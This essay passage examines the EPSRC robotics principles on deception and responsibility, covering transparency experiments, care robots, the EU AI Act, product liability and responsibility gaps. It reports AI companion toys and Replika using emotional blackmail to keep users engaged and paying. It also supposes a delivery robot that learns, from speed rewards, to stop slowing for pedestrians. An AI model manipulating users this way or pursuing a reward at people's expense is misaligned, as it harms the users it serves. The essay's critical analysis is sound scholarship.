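The drafters did not object to robots that seem to have feelings. In their commentary, Boden and colleagues call robot toys one of the great promises of robotics, because they can comfort people who lack the health, time, money or space to keep a pet. They also say a robot may acceptably, and sometimes desirably, give an impression of real intelligence.

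The EPSRC Principles raise the concern that once an owner is attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the owner or the family to satisfy them. Principle 4 allows a robot cat to purr when a widower strokes it. But if the cat whimpers that it is hungry until he pays for a monthly supply of virtual food, the manufacturer is using the illusion of hunger to take his money. A cat that says it is tired when its battery is low is a less clear case, but it is probably acceptable, since the machine really does need charging and this costs him almost nothing.

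Bryson gives the example of an owner who hires a house sitter so that their robot won't be lonely. The owner wastes money, although nobody has made a dishonest sales pitch or exploited them. The duty to make a robot's machine nature plain should prevent such mistakes, and it protects all users, not just vulnerable ones. Oddly, the version of Principle 4 for the general public omits this duty and forbids only using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users.

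The rule also omits illusions of competence, which may be more dangerous. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, worry that people will put a robot in charge of children because it seems to understand what is going on. They doubt that it could tell a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster. A current model might be able to tell them apart, but a parent who overestimates the robot is still taking a risk in other situations.

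### A way to "lift the curtain"

As a remedy, the drafters proposed that a robot's owner, and anyone else who deals with it, should always be able to find out what sort of machine it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They called this "lifting the curtain", after the scene in *The Wizard of Oz* in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working a machine. They asked whether every robot should have a visible bar code, and whether a parent should be able to look up a toy's functions in a database.

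Boden and colleagues left both questions open. They admit that this was the hardest of the five rules to word clearly, that they debated it at length, and that putting it into practice would take more thought. A database would help a careful parent who checks it before buying a toy, but it would do less for someone who meets a robot in a corridor and wants to know why it has stopped.

### Experiments with a live display

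Bryson and two colleagues at the University of Bath later tested a more immediate way to show people how a robot works. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes two experiments with R5, a small tracked robot that searches a pen for people. Its software has six goals, ranked by priority. By default it roams, for example, but it backs away if an obstacle is too close, and it stops and signals for help if its motors are straining. A display showed the goals as a diagram and highlighted the active ones.

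In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot and a researcher, and 23 of them also saw the display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, 27 of them while the display was on. Participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and rated its intelligence. A researcher scored the explanations for accuracy.

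| | Video only | Video with display | Real robot only | Real robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanation (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

In both experiments, the display made people's explanations much more accurate but didn't significantly change how intelligent the robot seemed. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) had already reported a p-value of 0.73 for intelligence in the video experiment. If the display had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 73% of the time.

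People who saw the display with the video were more likely to say that the robot was thinking. Wortham and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, and that participants were surprised by how much planning it took. The result only just reached statistical significance and did not recur with the real robot, so it is weak evidence. But neither experiment showed any sign that showing people how a robot works makes it seem less like a mind.

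Even with the display, the average score was only just over half marks. One viewer with a science or engineering degree thought R5 might be about to throw something into a bucket. R5 was also not designed to deceive anyone, and the researchers asked viewers what it was doing, not whether it had feelings. The experiments are therefore good evidence that designers can make a robot easier to understand, but weak evidence that this would keep the widower from being deceived about his robot cat.

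Later work tried displays that ordinary users might find more convenient. Wortham's thesis, *Using other minds*, reports that a spoken account of the robot's workings also improved understanding. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) built an augmented-reality tool that shows a robot's goals and priorities as it works.

### Robot companions for people with dementia

Paro is a furry robot seal used in therapy for older people. Sharkey and Sharkey are wary of such robots but acknowledge evidence that robot pets can improve vulnerable users' health and well-being. A resident with dementia who thinks Paro is a living animal may get more comfort from it than one who doesn't. Some roboticists object to Principle 4 for this reason. They build robots to make people feel less lonely, and they think this takes some deception.

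Bryson replies that experiments should settle whether emotional attachment to a robot requires deception. People become emotionally involved with fictional characters, and with objects that plainly have no mind, so attachment may not require a false belief. If experiments did show that deception was necessary, people could then weigh its benefits against its harms. The Bristol experiment gives Bryson weak support. Twelve of the 27 visitors who saw the display said they felt happy, compared with 5 of the 28 who saw only the robot, but the overall rise in reported emotion fell just short of statistical significance.

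This reply works for people who can understand an explanation and remember it, which someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do. Sharkey and Sharkey describe care homes that give residents ordinary baby dolls to prompt memories and conversation. Some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their beds for it.

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, are sceptical about applying Principle 4 to such cases, even though Sorell helped to write it. They argue that deception requires intentionally creating a false belief, and that in robotics it is wrong only when it serves the deceiver's interests. In their view, Paro's makers deceived nobody because they never meant anyone to think it was a real seal.

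Sharkey and Sharkey think this definition is too narrow because it focuses on the deceiver instead of the person deceived. A harmless butterfly that looks like an inedible one deceives birds without intending to, and the makers of the dolls had designed them for children. They argue that deception is wrong because of the harm it does, which can also be unintended. For example, a daughter might visit less often because the seal seems to be keeping her mother company.

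Their view is more useful to a care home deciding whether to buy a robot seal, since the resident's loss is the same whatever the manufacturer intended. Intention matters more when assigning blame afterwards. Even then, Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for any harmful deception they should have foreseen, and they criticise the marketing of the toy robot Cozmo as having "real emotions".

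Principle 4, as worded, doesn't forbid Paro, the robot seal, because comforting a resident is not exploiting them. Family and staff can look into how Paro works on the resident's behalf, and somebody should check whether people are visiting the resident less often.

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz suggested a law requiring robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and say it could spoil the comfort for those who need it. They would rather treat sensitive uses of robots like new medicines, prohibiting them until the manufacturer provides convincing evidence that they help. That is a heavy burden, especially as they concede that the harm to children from robot companions is still speculative, but it makes the company that profits pay for the research.

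### Who counts as vulnerable

Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, argues that Principle 4 is misleading because it never defines "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". "Vulnerable" is particularly difficult to define because vulnerability depends on the situation as well as the person. A widower who has been a hard-headed accountant all his life may still be easy to exploit in the months after his wife's death. Lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in machines, according to research that Sharkey and Sharkey cite. Carli (2024), in *Deception in social robotics*, goes further and treats human vulnerability as universal.

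A product can also create the weakness that its maker exploits. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerability for one's own or an institution's interest, and adds that making other people vulnerable is also wrong. The widower was not vulnerable to the machine's whimpering until he became fond of it, and the manufacturer designed it to produce that fondness.

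A designer therefore can't comply with Principle 4 just by keeping a product away from children and people with dementia. The drafters could have met much of Collins's objection by forbidding deceptive exploitation of anyone and asking for extra care where users are less able to recognize the deception. *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* makes a related proposal to judge degrees of deception by how vulnerable the user is. It suggests that trying to eliminate all deception may be pointless because people become attached to objects so readily.

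### Measuring transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary engineering standard, makes the transparency half of the duty measurable. Winfield, another of the drafters, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard has separate scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. On the users' scale, a robot reaches a low level if it comes with a manual explaining how it works in typical situations, a higher level if it can explain on request what it has just done, and a still higher level if it can explain what it would do in a situation the user describes.

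This is more precise than "lift the curtain", and a buyer could require a certain level in a contract. But a toy could explain itself perfectly and still beg a child for money, so a manufacturer with a high score may still violate the rest of Principle 4.

What users understand may also differ from what a designer tells them. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems, covering how explainable, legible and predictable people find it. Making a robot more predictable affected more than how predictable people found it. Transparency also affected trust and acceptance, though Wortham and Theodorou, in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, found the relationship complex, particularly outside industry. More trust is not always good, since someone who understands how a manipulative toy works ought to trust it less.

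### The EU AI Act

The European Union has made parts of Principle 4 enforceable. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists nine banned practices. They include harmful manipulation and deception, and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, both of which have been illegal since February 2025.

The ban on exploitation covers AI systems that take advantage of a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It applies if the aim or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, a company can break the law without meaning to, which puts the law closer to Sharkey and Sharkey than to Sorell and Draper. The list of vulnerabilities partly answers Collins, although it isn't obvious that a comfortably-off widower's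 grief counts as a "social situation". The ban on manipulation and deception has no such list, so it may protect him better.

The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities also began enforcing the Act more widely (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*). They bind companies that provide or deploy AI systems (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The Commission published guidelines in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), and Friedman (2026, *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*) warns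 designers that the familiar sparkle icon is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Chen, 2026, *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*).

Other parts of the Act are not yet in force. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed some requirements and extended the bans. The penalties for high-risk systems were still on hold when Article 50 took effect, according to Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026). The ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, takes effect in December 2026 and has little to do with robots.

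Article 50 requires less than the drafters wanted. A plastic dog with wheels is obviously a machine, so its maker may not have to say so. The owner still might not know what the dog records, or why its maker programmed it to sulk. Prescott's objection to the Principles also applies here, since people can treat something as alive while knowing that it isn't.

### Conversational toys

By 2025, companies were selling soft toys and small robots that used language models to talk with children. That November, the American consumer group PIRG reported that some of the toys it had tested acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave. *Bridge Over Troubled Water* cites reports that Replika, a companion chatbot, similarly used emotional blackmail to keep adults talking and persuade them to pay for upgrades.

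Principle 4 allows a talking rabbit that tells bedtime stories to laugh at a four-year-old's jokes and say that it likes dragons. It forbids the manufacturer from making the rabbit say "I'll be so lonely without you" to prolong a session, or express longing for a story pack that the parents must buy. The parents should also be able to find out where the rabbit sends its recordings, because a child may confide in a toy without realising that a company can use what the child says.

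It would be a poor excuse for the manufacturer to say that a language model came up with the line about loneliness. In a study that Sharkey and Sharkey cite, toddlers at one day-care centre bonded with a robot over five months, so a toy maker should expect children to become attached. The manufacturer can also easily test what the rabbit says when a child wants to stop playing, and change the design if the answer is a plea to continue.

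The rabbit would less clearly break the AI Act. Another half hour of play, or a few euros for a story pack, may not amount to "significant harm", though months of lost sleep might. Principle 4 has no such threshold, so it forbids more than the Act does, but no regulator can enforce it. European consumer law separately bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy things or to pester their parents for them, so a regulator may find it easier to act against the rabbit's sales pitch than against its pretended loneliness.

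## Finding the person legally responsible for a robot

In the plain version of Principle 5, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. In the semi-legal version, legal responsibility for the robot should be attributed to a person. The principle is meant to help people such as a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot, who may see only a box rolling away. A parent who objects to what a talking toy rabbit says has less need of this help, since the manufacturer's name is usually on the packaging.

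Boden and colleagues call this principle a practical framework for what the other four assume, that a robot is never legally responsible for anything. A human must therefore be responsible, and people need a way to find that person.

### Registers and licences

The drafters compared cars with pets. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency records a "registered keeper" for each car, but at the time nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The drafters preferred the system for cars, because people will want someone to stop a robot that is causing harm and may also want compensation. English law has since required owners to microchip dogs (from 2016) and cats (from 2024), and to keep their contact details on a database.

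Boden and colleagues suggested two ways to identify the person legally responsible for a robot. One is a licence and register like those for cars, covering either all robots or only those whose owner isn't obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school. The other is an online licence for each robot that anyone could search, naming the designer or manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot. This licence could also list what the robot does, as Principle 4 requires.

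The narrower register seems better because a robot vacuum cleaner rarely hurts a stranger, and burglars could use a public list of people with care robots to find frail people. An online licence goes out of date when the owner sells the robot, unless somebody has a duty to update it.

A 2017 Virginia law that allowed delivery robots on pavements requires each one to carry a plate or marker with the owner's name, contact information and a unique number. This achieves much of the aim of Principle 5, provided the injured person sees the plate.

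A name on a register is only a starting point for finding out who is responsible. When a speed camera photographs a car in Britain, the police write to the registered keeper, who may not have been driving but has to tell them who was. Boden and colleagues likewise saw a register as "a place to start" for an injured person. They wanted people to still be able to share or transfer liability under existing legal rules, perhaps with compulsory insurance. The semi-legal wording of Principle 5 obscures this, because "the person with legal responsibility" sounds like one person whom the law has identified before anything goes wrong.

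In his 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes four laws for people who build robots. The fourth requires robots and AI systems to indicate their "creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". A delivery robot might therefore carry the names of its manufacturer, the firm whose staff supervise it remotely and the grocery company that bought it.

Pasquale would also make the creator of a learning machine build in limits on how it can change, and a record of what influenced it. Anyone who hacks or disables those limits would become responsible for the robot's wrongdoing. This lets the creator off too easily. If a stranger can take over a robot with a Wi-Fi password, as Benn Jordan could with a Unitree robot dog, the manufacturer should share the responsibility. A register would also name only the manufacturer, not the stranger.

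### What an event recorder stores

Once the pedestrian knows whom to ask, she needs evidence of what the robot did. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called this recorder an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical not to have one.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. One record identifies the robot and another keeps track of what is in storage. The rest hold time-stamped data, which can include motor commands, the positions the motors reached, camera images, sound, spoken commands, and the robot's decisions and the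 reasons for them. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The draft requires the recorder to store the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, which implements Principle 5 in the robot itself. But almost all the operational data is optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. That makes some sense, since robots have different sensors, but a recorder could meet the standard while storing little more than the time and the responsible person's details. The draft also has no dedicated field for the robot's software version, though a manufacturer could add one.

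How much a recorder should store depends on the kind of accident. According to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's may keep only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds might be enough for a collision. In the paper's fictional case, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot doesn't call for help. A 30-second recording would have missed most of what had gone wrong with the robot. It had been losing its connection to the home's network for a day, and a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

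The same research project, RoboTIPS, tested recorders by staging accidents with volunteers and having investigators work out what had happened. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that in a July 2022 trial with a Pepper humanoid robot, two investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident from the scene, the witnesses and the logs. In June 2023, another team worked out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved and upset a girl, in a scenario that included a software virus.

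In the most informative trial, part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes this mock accident from February 2024. A warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps him lift, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, working alone, the worker drops a box on his own face.

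Because of a fault, the recorder had no readings from the worker's muscles. The remaining data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but without the muscle readings the investigators couldn't be confident that he hadn't pushed his colleague. In the second accident, every reading dropped to zero as he fell, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had switched it off. But a broken recorder could also produce zeros, so Winfield and colleagues recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators had trouble interpreting the data without an exoskeleton expert, and wished they had looked at the data before interviewing the witnesses.

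These trials are useful for finding practical faults, such as the missing heartbeat, before anyone depends on the evidence in court. They can't show how much a recorder improves an investigation, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. The people who ran the trials had also proposed the recorder.

### Who may read the recording

Aviation safety investigators want to learn from an accident, and the information they collect may not be used to punish staff or sue companies. Winfield and colleagues (2020) explain that this encourages people to speak openly. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of autonomous systems, would instead use the same certified record both for a blame-free inquiry and for deciding who owes how much.

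Without something like the second arrangement, the best evidence for the pedestrian's claim will stay with the safety team. A sensible compromise would be to protect what employees tell safety investigators but give the injured person the robot's data. Engineers who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet, but the robot's log will stay the same as long as the company can't edit it.

Companies may resist sharing what their robots record. Pattinson (2024) expects manufacturers of automated vehicles to regard details of the data they record as commercially sensitive. Recording also raises privacy problems, since a delivery robot's camera films everyone on the pavement. *Embodied AI* (2025) calls for standards that require robots to store their sensor data, and if possible their reasoning, from the minutes before an accident, but warns that this would give data thieves another target.

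Somebody also has to investigate accidents. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of no agency that did this for robots that work among people, and they doubted that Britain's regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise. Often the only option would be to ask the manufacturer, so they wanted robots to carry clear labels with the make, model and manufacturer's contact details, and cited Principle 5. The manufacturer would then be investigating itself, unless a court could make it hand over the evidence.

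The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some robots, to keep logs detailed enough for someone to trace how they functioned. Most robots now in use cannot keep such logs, according to *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026). But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

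### The EU Product Liability Directive

Clarke wanted the law to settle in advance who is liable for harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, does this for defective products. Under the directive, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

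The new directive explicitly makes software a product, apart from free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also makes a claim easier to prove:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case in court, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or caused the harm by obviously malfunctioning in ordinary use.
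- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The directive also helps the injured person find someone to sue. If she can't identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the shop or dealer that distributed the product to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable itself, which gives it a stronger reason to reply than Principle 5 does.

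The directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and EU countries have until 9 December to write it into national law. Some will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

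In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people sue when somebody was at fault, such as a business that used an AI system carelessly. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

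One Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison is fair, but the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger. There is a better case for new rules where the directive doesn't reach, such as claims against careless users or for harm during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, mentions testing as part of the debate. A developer can escape liability under the directive by proving that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service.

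### A delivery robot after a software update

Suppose a grocery company in an EU country buys forty new delivery robots in 2027. Their maker uses pedestrian-detection software from a supplier, and an outside firm employs the remote operators. The robots keep stopping for shadows, so the supplier writes an update that makes them stop less readily, and the maker installs it on the whole fleet. The next day, one robot classifies a woman in a dark coat as a shadow, hits her and breaks her wrist. The remote operator sees her but doesn't stop the robot in time.

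If there is a register, the woman can look up the number on the robot's side and find the grocery company. She can then ask the company to stop the other 39 robots, which run the same software. The table shows how the two systems treat each party.

| Party | Would a register name it? | Liability under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Perhaps, if the register covers makers as well as owners | Liable if the robot is defective, including its software |
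| Software supplier | Probably not | Also liable if its software made the robot defective |
| Grocery company, as owner | Yes | Not liable merely as owner, but may count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robots and puts them back into service |
| Remote operator | Probably not | Not liable for a moment's inattention, though the operator's firm might be if its service counts as a component of the robot |

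The maker can't defend itself by proving that the robots were safe when it sold them, because the directive rules out that defence if the defect comes from software or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the software or update was still under the maker's control. The maker could argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That argument should fail, because a test with a dark coat would have revealed the defect.

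The woman might persuade a court that driving straight into somebody is an obvious malfunction. Otherwise she can ask for the event recorder's data, the supplier's notes on the update and the results of any tests. The court may restrict who sees trade secrets, but can still order the maker to produce them. However, the directive does not require robots to have recorders. If no data was stored, she would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

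If the court finds both the maker and the supplier liable for €30,000, she can collect the whole sum from either. If the maker pays, it can try to recover money from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small business and the maker had waived that right in their contract. The remote operator's slow reaction does not reduce what the maker owes her, but her own carelessness might, for example if she had stepped backwards into the robot's path while filming it.

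So she can reliably use the register to find the grocery company, but the company usually isn't liable under the directive. She can still sue it under national law if it was at fault, for example if it kept the robots running after its staff had reported several near misses that morning. The same applies to the remote operator, whose employer would normally pay. In those claims she can't rely on the directive to help her prove fault. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped her there. None of these payments would settle whether anyone deserves moral blame.

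If the robots had gone on the market before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive would still apply to them. Lawyers could then argue over whether a later update is itself a new product.

### The British Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has gone further than a register by requiring a company to accept responsibility for a self-driving vehicle before it goes into use. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This can be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership between them, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The company is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the conditions of its authorisation.

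The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic offence, and a public register will record the suspension or withdrawal (Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains the procedure). If a vehicle has nobody on board who can take over, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey as well.

The Act calls a person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. This person is not criminally liable for how the car drives, including its use of lights and signals. The protection does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk can't rely on it. After taking control, the person may still be protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier, but not if their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

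Insurance makes it less urgent for the victim to find out who is legally responsible. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an earlier Act, from 2018, required insurers to compensate people injured in accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer can pay first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to choose between pursuing the maker and the software supplier.

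The 2024 Act is not yet fully in effect. Carrilho (2026) gives 2027 as the government's target for implementing it. The safety principles for authorising vehicles were still a draft in September 2026, and ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported that draft. The Act regulates automated vehicles "on roads and in other public places", but its authorisation scheme is for road vehicles, so a knee-high robot on a pavement may fall outside the scheme.

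### Legal personality for robots

Another proposal is to make the robot itself liable. In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution based on Mady Delvaux's draft report. Parliament asked the Commission to consider options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register that would link each robot to its fund. It kept the draft's idea of "electronic persons" as a long-term option, but stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

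A company is a legal person that can own money and be sued, though it has no mind. If the delivery robot had the same status and its own fund, the woman could sue the robot without working out whether the maker, the supplier or the operator had made the mistake. This would help most when a robot had learned from thousands of people over several years and nobody could trace the harm to a particular decision. Businesses would also know in advance how much they stood to lose.

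Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, replied in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make robots legal persons, whether or not robots are conscious. They object that people could use the robot to avoid liability. If the robot's fund holds €10,000 and the woman's losses come to €30,000, she is not compensated for the other €20,000, while the grocery company keeps the money it made from the robot's deliveries. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they would have to work out when to do the same for robots.

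A penalty would also not deter a robot as it deters a company. Someone else would have supplied the money in the robot's fund, and losing it would make the robot's designers more careful only if they had to refill it.

Supporters of electronic personality could answer that the law should require a large fund or full insurance. That would protect the woman, but it could be done without making the robot a legal person. Cars already have compulsory insurance without being persons, so the extra legal status adds little except the risk that somebody will use it to avoid responsibility.

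Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* critiques a report that recommended compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It argues that the scheme might work but would shift much of the responsibility to insurers, who already worry that many autonomous cars could fail at once. The forty delivery robots pose the same risk, because they all received the faulty update on the same night. Even so, the critique suggests that insurance may encourage safety better than a fund, presumably because an insurer can charge a careless maker more.

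The European Parliament later changed its position. In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because harm involving them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

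## When no person seems fully responsible, or the wrong one is blamed

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn would cause some harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Such a case is now called a responsibility gap. In 2020, the European Parliament traced nearly all harm by AI systems to somebody's decisions.

### Matthias's argument

The argument has five steps:

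1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that goes on learning after its sale changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict what it will do.
3. The operator often can't supervise it either, because the machine has more information or reacts faster.
4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
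5. Some harms will therefore have nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The maker of an ordinary product hands control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who lights a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that. A learning machine disrupts this division of responsibility because no manual can list what it will do after a year of use.

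One of Matthias's examples is lifts that learn where people tend to wait. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he or she misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The lifts learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Another is a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

Suppose a delivery robot also learns on the street. Pedestrians step aside when it doesn't slow down, and the groceries arrive sooner, so it learns not to slow down, a behavior no engineer programmed. One day it hits a blind man who doesn't step aside.

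The maker could not have predicted that collision, but it could have predicted that a robot rewarded for speed might learn to be pushy, and it could have set a limit that learning can't change. We blame people for carelessness even when they could foresee only a general risk like this. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a nursery is careless even without knowing which child will pick it up. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is probably the main one for the blind man.

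Learning during use is also a design choice. Matthias expected useful machines to have no clear separation between training and operation, but companies train and test much of today's robot software before installing the same version on every robot. This lets them test the software they sell, though not in every situation.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, but the argument is much weaker for liability. The EU's product liability rules don't depend on carelessness, so a victim can be compensated even when no one is to blame.

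### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identified them correctly, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, a court would try the pilot for a war crime.

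Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. A machine that learns may also make choices they neither intended nor foresaw, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thinks blaming the officer is good enough for existing weapons, but becomes unfair as a weapon comes closer to really choosing its own targets. It makes no sense to blame the machine itself, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

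According to Sparrow, the least we owe an enemy is that somebody can answer for the decision to kill. If nobody can, he thinks using the weapon is unethical. Here he disagrees with Matthias, who thinks society can't do without learning machines.

Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because battles are speeding up and an enemy can cut the link to the operator. Approval may also mean little, since a fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked "foe" relies on the software that labelled it.

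Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but who can't bear full responsibility for them. The comparison seems to me to weaken the conclusion that nobody is to blame. When a commander sends armed children into a village, most people blame the commander severely because nobody could control what the children would do. The same reasoning applies to an officer who releases a weapon knowing that its choices are unpredictable. Most of the roboticists whom Moshkina and Arkin surveyed likewise blamed the military authorities.

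### Replies to the responsibility gap

In 2010 a group led by the computer scientist Keith Miller drafted five rules on moral responsibility for computing artefacts, usually called "The Rules". A computing artefact is anything that includes a running computer program, so a robot counts. Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it as part of a wider system of people and machines. Under the second rule, sharing responsibility doesn't reduce each person's part. If ten engineers work on the delivery robot, each is still as responsible as one engineer working alone would have been.

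The others make people responsible for how they knowingly use an artefact, require a reasonable effort to consider the surrounding system, and forbid deceiving users about the artefact or its effects.

The Rules reject the inference from "nobody had full control" to "nobody is to blame". They require only partial control, which several people can have, and reasonable foresight, which is less than Matthias demands. But they leave a small gap, because they don't cover effects that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. They also don't specify which of the ten engineers, or which company, has to answer the blind man's letter.

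Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denying that technology creates any special gap in responsibility. He rejects the premise that responsibility has fixed conditions that may go unmet when a machine is involved. He describes holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons and demanding change as well as blaming, and that can adapt to new technology. This is persuasive as a description of what people do after an accident. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know whether the blame is deserved, since a flexible practice can adapt in unfair ways.

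Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, also reject the requirement of control. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a military robot's actions in advance, which they call a "blank check". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does something like this for companies. Such an agreement can settle who has to explain and who has to pay. I doubt it can settle moral blame, because a general who signs for a robot's future killings does not commit them by signing.

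Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but deny that they are always bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare robots with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as engineers can feasibly make it. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a gap, because a machine can relieve people of choices in which every option is terrible.

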